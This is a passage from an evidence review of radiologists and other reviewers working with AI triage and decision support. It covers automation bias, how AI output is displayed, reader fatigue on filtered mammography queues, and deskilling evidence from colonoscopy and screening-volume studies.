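Residents' confidence also rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. In 325 readings only their confidence changed, and they attributed 83% of those changes to trust in the AI. Extra confidence is welcome if the first answer was right, but it makes a wrong answer harder to correct.

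### Arrival in the queue as a label

Hiding the AI's score does not fully hide its judgement, because how a case is routed reveals part of it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, exams on the worklist for two readers nearly always had a score of 10, so a reader would have known the likely score even if it had been hidden. Eisemann and colleagues describe a tab in the German PRAIM study's AI viewer that listed only exams tagged "normal", so that they could be read faster, one after another. Readers using that tab knew before opening each exam that the AI had tagged it "normal".

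Experiments have produced mixed results on whether it helps to tell people why a case was sent to them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) used wildlife conservation data and a system that passed cases to people when its predictions were unreliable. People judged these cases more accurately when they knew the system had deferred to them but did not see its prediction.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians worked with an AI that made several predictions about each patient and withheld some of them. Withholding them partly offset the harm that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions, but clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld a prediction made significantly more false negative errors. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

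A programme that hides the score should tell reviewers why cases are sent to their queue. Reviewers should read a case differently if the AI was unsure about it than if the AI found it suspicious, and they could take an empty score field to mean either or neither. The notice can also include the prevalence in the queue.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

In the best-known early demonstration, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with BI-RADS categories that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

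| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category, AI right | Correct category, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the radiologists never read the same exams without AI, so the drop in each row can't be attributed to automation bias alone. If the 12 exams with wrong suggestions were also harder, accuracy would have been lower on them anyway. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

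*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing comparison and used a real product. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit's software while a camera tracked their eyes. The software marked every area that it scored 10 or higher out of 100. The researchers picked exams on which the software often failed, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy exams it had falsely flagged.

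| Readers' median result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity, healthy exams the AI flagged | 21% | 39% |

Readers without AI had already recalled most of the women whose exams the AI falsely flagged, so the AI's marks may have looked mild by comparison. That could explain why readers improved on these exams with AI, even though a false mark should attract false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy exam that six of the ten readers flagged without AI. The software put three marks on it, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers then flagged it. A score of 35 on a worrying spot could easily reassure a reader.

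Both results moved towards fewer recalls, as they did when Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave radiologists the same company's software. A generally stricter standard for recall could explain part of each result, and the round with AI always came second. However, eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, according to the researchers' comments in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

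On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Taib and colleagues attribute the readers' missed cancers to this reduced search. This 6% drop seems too small to explain such a large loss of sensitivity, so readers probably also looked at some tumours and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them. On exams that the AI falsely flagged, fixations were slightly shorter. AuntMinnie wrongly reports this result as applying to the cancers that the AI missed.

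Less experienced reviewers may be more easily misled by false marks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

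### From a test full of errors to daily practice

These experiments measure what happens after the AI makes a mistake. The harm in daily practice also depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether people would have got the case right without it. Lunit's software missed 14 of the 40 cancers in Taib and colleagues' test, and readers without AI caught most of those 14. But in ordinary screening, people often miss the same cancers as the AI. In the Spanish study that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, the overlap was so complete that seeing the software's low scores could not have made readers miss any more cancers.

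Readers who notice many mistakes may also become more sceptical of the AI than they would be of a product that seems right for weeks at a time, which makes even the size of the effect uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying Dratsch and colleagues' figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and its error rate artificial. The experiments still show that wrong advice can mislead even experienced readers, and they allow a fair comparison of displays if each is tested on the same cases.

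In PRAIM, a study of real screening, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged "normal", or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, the software had tagged about 107,000 exams "normal", and radiologists found 25 cancers in them, or 0.23 per 1,000. The tag may have led readers to overlook cancers. If it caused the whole difference, readers missed roughly 16 cancers because of it, or 0.06 per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with an estimated overall gain of 1.0 per 1,000.

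The difference could still be due to chance, or to radiologists' freedom to choose their software, which may have moved a few tagged cancers into the control group. Even so, the estimate shows how a display can nearly halve cancer detection in the exams that the AI wrongly clears and still do little harm overall, because there are so few such exams. With a less accurate filter, the same bias would lead radiologists to miss many more cancers.

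### Comparing the displays

The table summarises five ways of using the AI's judgement. Few studies have compared them directly, so some entries are inferences from how each display works.

| Display | Time | Error it reduces | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | Saves time on low scores | False alarms on low scores, misses on high ones | Missing a cancer with a low score |
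| AI after a first judgement | Gives up most of that saving | Cancers overlooked at first | Reversing a correct judgement, or ignoring good advice |
| AI only for uncertain cases | Adds a step to a minority of cases | Errors made in doubt | Leaving confident errors uncorrected |
| Marks without a score | Probably grows with the number of marks | Overlooking a suspicious spot | Missing unmarked cancers, dismissing faint ones |
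| Verdict with cited evidence | Saves time where checking is quicker than searching | Overlooking facts in long files | Accepting a wrong verdict that seems well supported |

#### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

Showing reviewers the AI's score at the start saves the most time. In the South Korean chest X-ray study, radiologists read X-rays without a detected abnormality about two seconds faster when they could see the AI's result. Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the score is a popular safeguard, though the evidence for it is relatively weak.

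AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in Milan in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. Radiologists followed a wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they saw it after their own reading, they gave up a correct answer in 61 of 180 (33.9%), only four fewer.

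The two rates measure slightly different things, because some of the 65 errors would have happened without AI, whereas all 61 reversals began with a correct answer. A first judgement therefore gave little protection here, although Filippo Pesapane, who led the study, recommends one.

Adding heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the AI, cut both rates to about 17%. That may overstate their value, partly because the heatmap session came last. The researchers had also altered the recommendation, while the heatmap presumably still reflected the AI's original analysis, so readers could have spotted the error from the mismatch. When the AI itself makes a mistake, its heatmap may support the wrong recommendation.

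A first judgement can also make people too attached to their own answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) found that veterinary radiologists who had recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not the AI was right, and found its advice less useful. They took no longer to complete the task. The October 2026 study from Iran is consistent with this. The AI's sensitivity was 80.6%, far above that of the four junior radiologists. Seeing its output after their first answer raised their sensitivity by only three to four percentage points, and their specificity fell by about one point. Ahmadinejad and colleagues suggest that the radiologists did not fully trust the risk scores.

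PRAIM's safety net is a one-sided version of the late display, since it could add a recall but could not lead a reviewer to drop a correct suspicion.

#### Only when the reviewer is unsure

Ahmadinejad and colleagues compared several ways of combining the same readings, but none of them showed the AI's judgement only for uncertain exams. In the table, an exam marked uncertain counts as neither a correct detection nor a correct clearance, which makes the first two rows look worse.

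| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist without AI | 54.8% | 83.6% |
| Radiologist after seeing the AI | 59.0% | 82.4% |
| AI decides the uncertain exams | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| The more suspicious of the two decides | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| AI alone | 80.6% | 75.4% |

The abstract lists a specificity of 91.1% for the version in the fourth row, but that figure belongs to the version in the third. Going with the more suspicious opinion found the most cancers but raised more false alarms than letting the AI decide the uncertain exams. Simply displaying the AI's output achieved much less than either rule.

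Readers marked about 14% of exams as uncertain, so showing the AI's judgement only on those exams would add little time. But these are the cases where reviewers are most likely to defer to the AI, as the Romanian residents did. Reviewers would also get no help with errors they make confidently, including tumours they never notice.

#### Marks without a score

In Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked exams from 220 women after a first reader, who was either an AI or a colleague. They saw boxes around suspicious areas but no score. Across both kinds of first reader, they cleared 193 of 394 breasts that the first reader had wrongly flagged. But when the first reader had missed a cancer, they found it in only 20 of 52 readings. An unnecessary box is easier to correct than a missing one,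 because it shows the reviewer where to look.

Half of the time, the radiologists knew who had drawn the boxes. Knowing this raised the share of readings in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%, so naming the source seems worthwhile. They also dismissed 13 correct boxes around cancers, all drawn by the AI, and knowing the source made no clear difference to how often they did so. Most of these cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries. Without a score, a reader can't tell whether a box marks a faint suspicion or a strong one.

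Reading time rises with the number of marks. In Taib and colleagues' test, where marks came with scores, the median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. Complicated exams get more marks, so the marks may not account for the whole difference.

#### Cited evidence alongside a verdict

When a case consists of documents, the AI can point reviewers to the passages behind its judgement. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles. A court can grant a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, but staff must first check that the creditor's papers meet over a dozen requirements. Staff have about four minutes per case, and the files average 55 pages.

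The assistant takes these steps:

1. It finds the pages relevant to a requirement.
2. It extracts the quotes and tables that bear on it.
3. It locates each one in the original file and drops any that it can't find.
4. It writes a short explanation with citations and a verdict of "satisfied" or "not satisfied".

Reviewers thus see the evidence alongside a verdict. Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases, either with or without the assistant. On the average requirement, those who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 12.8 seconds faster, a time saving of about a quarter. They saved the most time on requirements that meant searching many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some on requirements that unaided students would have got right.

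No group saw the verdict without the citations or the reverse, so the study can't show how much the citations contributed. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that comes closer to showing this. Among 206 law students, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This suggests that evidence can save time without a verdict.

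Citations, like marks on a mammogram, help reviewers check what the AI found but do little to help them find a passage it overlooked. Of the 19 cases with a defect in the evidence for the debtor's address, assisted students caught 12 and unaided students 13. This one comparison proves nothing, but a programme should count missed defects separately from overall accuracy, which depends mostly on the many valid cases.

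### Measuring how often the AI reverses a correct judgement

A team can test its own display on past cases whose true status it knows.

1. Choose cancers and healthy exams from the remaining queue, and include enough AI errors to measure. Record how often each kind of error occurs in the full queue.
2. Have each reviewer record a judgement without the AI, and lock it.
3. Show the AI's output as the live system would, and record the final judgement.
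4. On a random share of cases, ask for a second look without showing the AI. This reveals how often people change their minds anyway.
5. Calculate the rates below separately for cancers and healthy exams, and by level of experience.

*Harmful reversal rate* = correct judgements changed to wrong ones / correct first judgements on cases the AI got wrong

*Helpful reversal rate* = wrong judgements changed to correct ones / wrong first judgements on cases the AI got right

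The Milan study divided its 61 harmful reversals by all 180 readings, but only readings with a correct first answer could be reversed in this way. If about 86% of first answers were correct, as on the exams with unaltered advice, the harmful reversal rate among those readings was about 39%.

The rates of harmful and helpful reversals have to be weighted by how often each situation arises. Suppose reviewers first catch 800 of 1,000 cancers, and the AI misses 60 of those 800. If reviewers reverse 30% of those 60 correct calls after seeing the AI's judgement, they lose 18 cancers. If the AI flags 120 of the 200 cancers that reviewers missed, and reviewers change their minds on 25% of them, they recover 30. Reviewers therefore catch 12 more cancers overall when they see the AI's judgement, even though they follow bad advice at a higher rate than good advice.

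Small tests give only a rough estimate. With 15 harmful reversals among 50 correct first judgements, the true rate could be from about 19% to 44%. To test a display that shows the score from the start, the team needs two rounds several weeks apart, with half of the reviewers using the AI in the first round and the other half in the second.

A log can supplement the test in daily work. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends writing one line whenever the radiologist overrules the AI or the reverse. The team should also repeat the test after software updates. Hall quotes an editorial in which the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance.

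## Pacing work on a queue of hard cases

An AI filter can shorten a reviewer's day but make each hour more tiring. In ordinary screening, radiologists read many plainly normal mammograms between the difficult ones. If the normal exams give radiologists some rest, filtering them out removes that rest. *Between automation and alienation* (Can and Nawabi, 2026) calls these easier stretches "restorative low-load intervals" and warns against eliminating them.

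Based on PRAIM's reading times, a reader ordinarily covers about 71 exams an hour and spends 28 minutes of it on the 42 tagged normal. If the software closed the tagged exams, the reader could cover about 54 of the harder exams an hour instead of 29, an increase of about 85%. Readers who went home early would still read the same number of hard exams in a day, but if managers filled the freed time with more of the remaining queue, the daily number would nearly double.

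Removing easy cases might also help keep readers alert by making the queue more varied. The protocol of an English screening trial, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes ordinary screen reading as repetitive and "frequently intellectually unchallenging". Psychologists attribute lapses of attention to too little mental work as well as too much.

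Commentators in 2026 have mostly stressed the risk of giving reviewers a queue of hard cases. Nash and colleagues expect more fatigue, and Parikh and Lexa suggest that reading only highly complex scans all day may cause stress. Neither paper cites a test of its claim. Can and Nawabi support their point about restorative intervals with a study of burnout among British interventional radiologists. No published trial appears to have compared reviewers' fatigue on filtered and unfiltered lists.

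The available evidence comes from ordinary case lists, laboratory tests and surveys. It covers loss of vigilance over minutes within a batch, tiredness over hours within a shift, and burnout over months or years. A schedule that prevents one may do little for the others.

### Vigilance within a batch

A vigilance decrement is a decline in how well a person detects targets as they keep searching. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Such findings led to rules requiring a break every 10 to 15 minutes in British cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in European airport baggage screening. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found only four studies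 of real work among 608 publications on the subject.

Two readers usually read a batch of mammograms in the same order, so if their attention fades, both could miss cancers in the women at the end. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports an English trial of opposite reading orders as a remedy, with 360 readers at 46 centres. Software randomly assigned each batch to the same order for both readers or to opposite orders.

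| | Same order | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 597,505 | 596,642 |
| Cancers detected | 5,212 (0.87%) | 5,272 (0.88%) |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

Reversing the order made no clear difference. The researchers had hoped to find one more cancer per 2,000 women, and the confidence interval excludes a gain that large. In most centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that hid it. But the typical batch had only 35 exams, and readers need only about 20 to 30 minutes for 40 exams, so the trial could have missed a slower decline in performance.

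The 2024 analysis used the same trial's data to study longer sessions. It combined consecutive batches into sessions of up to 200 exams if the reader had not paused for 20 minutes or more between them. Over such a session, the average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds and the recall rate from 4.7% to 3.2%. The researchers found no significant change in cancer detection and concluded that there was no vigilance decrement.

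That conclusion is slightly too strong. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional exams. This compounds to a fall of about 8% over 200 exams, with a confidence interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

Norwegian data show a decline of about the same size. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings and defined a break as a gap of at least 15 minutes. Between the 10th and 200th exams after a break, the cancers readers flagged fell 10%, from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings. The table gives the study's adjusted estimates, from which *d′* and *c* can be calculated.

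| Position since last break | Sensitivity | Specificity | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th exam | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 150th exam | 85.9% | 95.9% | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 300th exam | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.8 | 0.46 |

The Norwegian readers became stricter but no worse at telling cancers from healthy exams. Sensitivity here counts only cancers that screening found, so it leaves out those both readers missed. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the low-prevalence effect may partly explain this shift toward strictness. If so, the shift might be weaker in a filtered queue.

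Neither country's data can show whether easy exams provide rest, because most exams on the lists were easy. That may be why readers coped with 200 exams.

Laboratory tests resemble a filtered queue more closely. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six studies in which 41% to 76% of the cases were abnormal. Sensitivity fell by eight percentage points over 100 chest X-rays and by 41 points over 100 chest CT scans, but it didn't fall significantly in sets of 27 or 50 mammograms. Detection can therefore decline even when positives are frequent. However, the CT scans scrolled at a fixed speed, so readers couldn't slow down for a difficult one, and none of the studies was designed to measure decline over a session.

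Control over pace may matter most. In the 2024 paper's experiment with 22 airport baggage screeners, there was little sign of a decline when images arrived at a low or medium rate, but a decline developed when they arrived at a high rate.

### Tiredness over a working day

In 2022, Michael Bernstein and colleagues examined whether time of day affected how 18 American radiologists read 97,671 mammograms. The Hospitalist reports that among the nine with less than five years' experience after training, the odds of a false positive rose by about 12% an hour for tomosynthesis and 9% for standard mammography. At 12% an hour, the odds would roughly double in six hours. The odds hardly changed among the nine more experienced radiologists.

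The researchers suggest that junior radiologists compensated for fatigue by recalling more women. But the study recorded the time of day, not when each shift began, and the radiologists did not receive exams at random. These data don't fully support The Hospitalist's opening line, which refers to radiologists "who had worked more hours that day".

Other radiology work also shows more errors late in a shift. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours. In the last two hours, 2% of their preliminary reports had major discrepancies with the final reports, compared with 1% earlier. In a study of 2.9 million exams, major discrepancies were more common in longer shifts, at higher volumes, and towards the end of a shift.

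The direction of the change is less consistent in breast screening. Backmann and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' sensitivity fell through the day but their specificity rose, meaning their false alarm rate fell. A programme therefore can't assume that tired readers will recall more women.

A filter could reduce this problem if it shortens the shift. But the effect on junior radiologists was larger for tomosynthesis, which involves hundreds of images per exam instead of four. If effort per exam explains that difference, less experienced readers might also tire sooner on a filtered queue.

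### Burnout and mental workload

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, surveyed 6,726 Chinese radiologists in 2023. They classed radiologists as burnt out if they scored high on emotional exhaustion or detachment from patients. After weighting the groups to make them comparable, they found burnout in 40.9% of regular AI users and 38.6% of the others. The odds of burnout were higher still among those who used AI consistently.

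The survey can't show that AI caused the difference, because it measured AI use and burnout at the same time. Overworked radiologists may turn to AI for help. Before weighting, AI users read a median of 131 images a day, compared with 100 for the others, and some of that gap remained afterwards. Liu and colleagues highlight a stronger link among radiologists with high workloads, but the interaction between workload and AI use was not statistically significant. Radiologists reported how often they used AI to interpret images, not whether it removed their easy cases.

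In the other large Chinese survey, radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. That could mean that people adapt to AI, or that those who found it exhausting had stopped using it.

Evidence on mental workload is even thinner. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, found 21 studies that used established questionnaires. All the pooled benefits came from software that drafts notes from conversations with patients. Only three studies concerned medical imaging, and all tested tools that assist with reading cases, so they offer little guidance on what happens when AI removes cases. In a German study of prostate MRI, the workload score did not change significantly, but reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the imaging evidence as very low.

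### Scheduling the work

#### Session length

European guidelines from 2006 said that readers' performance declines after 30 to 40 minutes, although Backmann and colleagues note that such advice was based mainly on expert opinion. The English researchers now recommend letting readers work through up to 200 ordinary mammograms if they wish. For breast MRI, *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that accuracy tended to worsen beyond 50 scans per batch. It also cites a suggested optimum of 60 to 70 per batch for mammograms.

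Sessions on a filtered queue are better limited by minutes than by number of exams, because the exams take longer. At PRAIM's average times, 60 exams take about 50 minutes on an ordinary list and 67 minutes on a filtered queue. A programme could start with sessions of about an hour and lengthen them if the logs show no decline. An hour is a cautious starting point, since nobody has tested which length is best.

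#### Protected breaks

In most laboratory experiments, breaks reduce the loss of vigilance. But in the English data, the recall rate rose again after each break without a clear gain in cancers found. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) reported a similar pattern at one centre, where readers recalled more women in the first ten exams after a break than in the next ten. A compulsory break every 20 minutes could therefore produce many more false alarms.

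It seems better to let readers choose when to stop and to protect them from interruptions while they work. In an airport study, screeners who could work for up to an hour and stop when they wished detected as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes. They also felt more engaged. Junior radiologists may still need a planned break late in the day. Ana Lourenco, who co-wrote the 2022 American study, proposes comparing scheduled breaks with no breaks.

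#### Mixed lists

Nash and colleagues suggest keeping a mixed list or adding random normal exams. Nobody has tested whether this reduces fatigue, and returning a fifth of the closed exams to readers would use up about a fifth of the reading time saved. If rest is the only aim, a break of the same length may work better. Normal exams are easier to justify if they also serve as practice or as a check on the filter.

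#### Caps that account for difficulty

A fixed quota of exams becomes harder to meet when a filter removes the quick ones. A programme can account for this by weighting each exam by its expected reading time. Using PRAIM's times, an exam tagged normal counts as 0.8 of an average exam and any other as 1.3, so a quota of 100 average exams becomes 75 from the remaining queue. The evidence linking volume with errors supports some limit, but no study has tested this weighting. Time is an imperfect measure of effort, since a quick decision about a faint shadow may be more tiring than a long look through earlier images.

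Pay may need to change too. Parikh and Lexa point out that many American radiologists' pay depends on a measure of output that doesn't account for case complexity. At PRAIM's reading times, a radiologist paid a fixed amount per exam would earn 25% less per hour on the remaining queue.

#### No automatic rise in quotas

Can and Nawabi warn that managers may turn time savings into higher productivity targets. No trial has tested a freeze on quotas, but the near doubling of hard exams per day is reason enough not to refill the schedule immediately. Refilling it would also undermine the case for long sessions, because the English readers chose when to stop. A sensible rule is to leave part of the freed time empty for the first few months and raise quotas only after checking the logs.

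### Warning signs in the reading logs

A programme that records the time of each decision can adapt the English and Norwegian methods.

1. Put each reader's decisions in order of time. Treat a gap of 20 minutes or more as a break, and number the exams since the last one.
2. Leave out the first exam after each break. When calculating average times, also leave out readings longer than ten minutes.
3. Compare early and late exams within sessions of similar length. Otherwise, if fast readers with low recall rates work the longest sessions, readers in general will seem to speed up and become stricter.
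4. Randomise the order of exams, or compare those with similar AI scores. If the worklist puts the highest scores first, later exams will be easier and contain fewer cancers, which can look like a tired reader.
5. Repeat the comparison by hours since the start of the shift, separately for junior and experienced readers.

Shorter reading times alone are not a sign of trouble. By the end of a 200-exam session, the English readers were 25% faster and recalled 30% fewer women, without a clear loss of detection.

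| Late in a session or shift | Likely explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Faster reading, fewer recalls, steady detection | Readers have settled into the task | None |
| Faster reading, fewer recalls, more misses | Stricter standard or shorter search | Shorten sessions |
| More recalls, no more cancers found | Tiredness, especially among junior readers | Move their reading earlier or add a break |
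| Slower reading, more misses | Tiredness or unusually hard cases | Check the case mix, then reduce the load |

With double reading, a programme can count a miss whenever one reader clears a cancer that the other flags. It can identify these misses within weeks of each exam, but the count excludes cancers that both readers missed. With single reading, the programme has to wait for interval cancers to appear.

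A programme can detect a change in recalls much sooner than a change in misses. In the staffing example of 100,000 women a year, readers make about 97,000 readings of the remaining queue. If the programme compared the first and second halves of sessions, it would need about 7,000 readings, or four weeks' work, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the recall rate from 9% to 11%. For the same chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 88% to 84%, it would need about 2,400 readings of exams with cancer, which would take nearly two years. Smaller programmes could get an answer sooner by pooling their logs or by inserting exams with known cancers at random positions in the queue.

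## Keeping skills when normal cases disappear

Readers learn what healthy people look like from the exams that a filter closes. Tiredness can show up in reading logs within weeks, but a gradual loss of skill could take years to show.

Normal exams show readers how much healthy people differ. Nash and colleagues point out that a normal chest X-ray may look different in a young person and in an elderly patient with chronic lung disease. They add that confidently calling an image normal can be harder than spotting disease. Seeing normal exams often may also keep a reader's standard steady, since a faint shadow is less alarming to someone who has recently seen many harmless ones. It probably makes readers faster too, because a familiar pattern needs less checking. These benefits are plausible, but no published study seems to have tested them by removing normal exams.

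If AI filters out normal cases, experienced readers could lose practice, trainees might never acquire the skill, and a programme that had to switch off its AI could have too few people able to read a full list. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in only one clinical study, on colonoscopy.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on.

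The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with unassisted ones from the three months after. It left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

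The study's weakest point is that the patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists. The centres' diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen without any loss of skill. The largest drop, 12.1 percentage points, came at the centre with the highest starting rate (39.7%), so part of the fall could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

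The results with the software switched on add to this doubt. Endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the unassisted rate before AI, although randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. A change in patients would explain both low rates. A loss of skill could explain them only if the software failed to make up for it.

Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary changes over time are unlikely to explain the result, because such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change in a few months. The same argument counts against AI having eroded their skills. Reduced effort is more plausible over so short a period, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it.

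Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

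| Detection without AI | Before AI | While AI was in use on other days | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | – | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither Norwegian group had changed significantly. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval was from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. A fall as large as the Polish one (31%) is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. These endoscopists also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to become dependent.

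The Norwegian trial measured performance after AI use had ended, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, so the trial is not a replication. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish design. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years. But doctors' ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill, and the patient groups differed despite statistical matching. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, which the team attributes mainly to unmeasured differences between the groups in its *Reply to Henry and East*.

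The Polish result is therefore a reason to monitor unaided performance, but it is not yet good evidence that AI erodes skill. In a published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues call the result hypothesis-generating. They also point out that if using AI weakens doctors' unaided work, trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI will make the AI look better than it is, because the control group does worse. The 16 radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial read scans from both groups, so this could have happened there, though nothing shows that it did.

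All of this evidence applies only indirectly to filtered queues. Colonoscopy software assists with every patient and removes none, so endoscopists still see as many normal bowels as before, though they may stop practising the search for abnormalities. Readers of filtered queues still search every exam they receive, but they no longer see the ordinary ones.

### Reading volume and accuracy

Studies of reading volume are more relevant, because readers who see fewer mammograms mostly see fewer normal ones. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) covered 759 readers in England, who examined the mammograms of 6.1 million women over three years. The table gives its estimates for readers with different workloads.

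| Mammograms read per year | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

Readers with higher volumes raised fewer false alarms and found just as many cancers, as would be expected if volume mainly teaches people what to ignore. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* reports a similar pattern in a Spanish test in which 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The seven who did not routinely read mammograms had almost the same sensitivity as the others (84% against 85%) but lower specificity (56% against 66%).

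The English data can't show that volume caused the difference. Managers may give more exams to readers who already raise few false alarms. High-volume readers also tend to work longer sessions, and recall rates fall as a session goes on. The study had no information on years of experience. Results elsewhere vary. *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances* cites studies in which higher volume was associated with better specificity, worse specificity or no difference.

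If volume caused the whole difference, a reader who went from 5,000 mammograms a year to 2,000 would, per 1,000 women screened, recall about five more and find the same number of cancers. A filter's effect could be smaller, because it removes the most obviously normal exams, and readers may learn little from those. It could also be larger, because English readers with low volumes still saw the full range of normal exams, which readers using a filter would not.

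### Minimum volumes after a 60% cut

Many screening programmes require readers to interpret a minimum number of mammograms each year. A filter that closes exams could realistically cut their reading by 60%. In a Norwegian simulation, Bergan and colleagues found that closing low-scoring exams would remove 55% to 71% of the reading, depending on the threshold, but would also miss 2% to 3% of the cancers found at screening.

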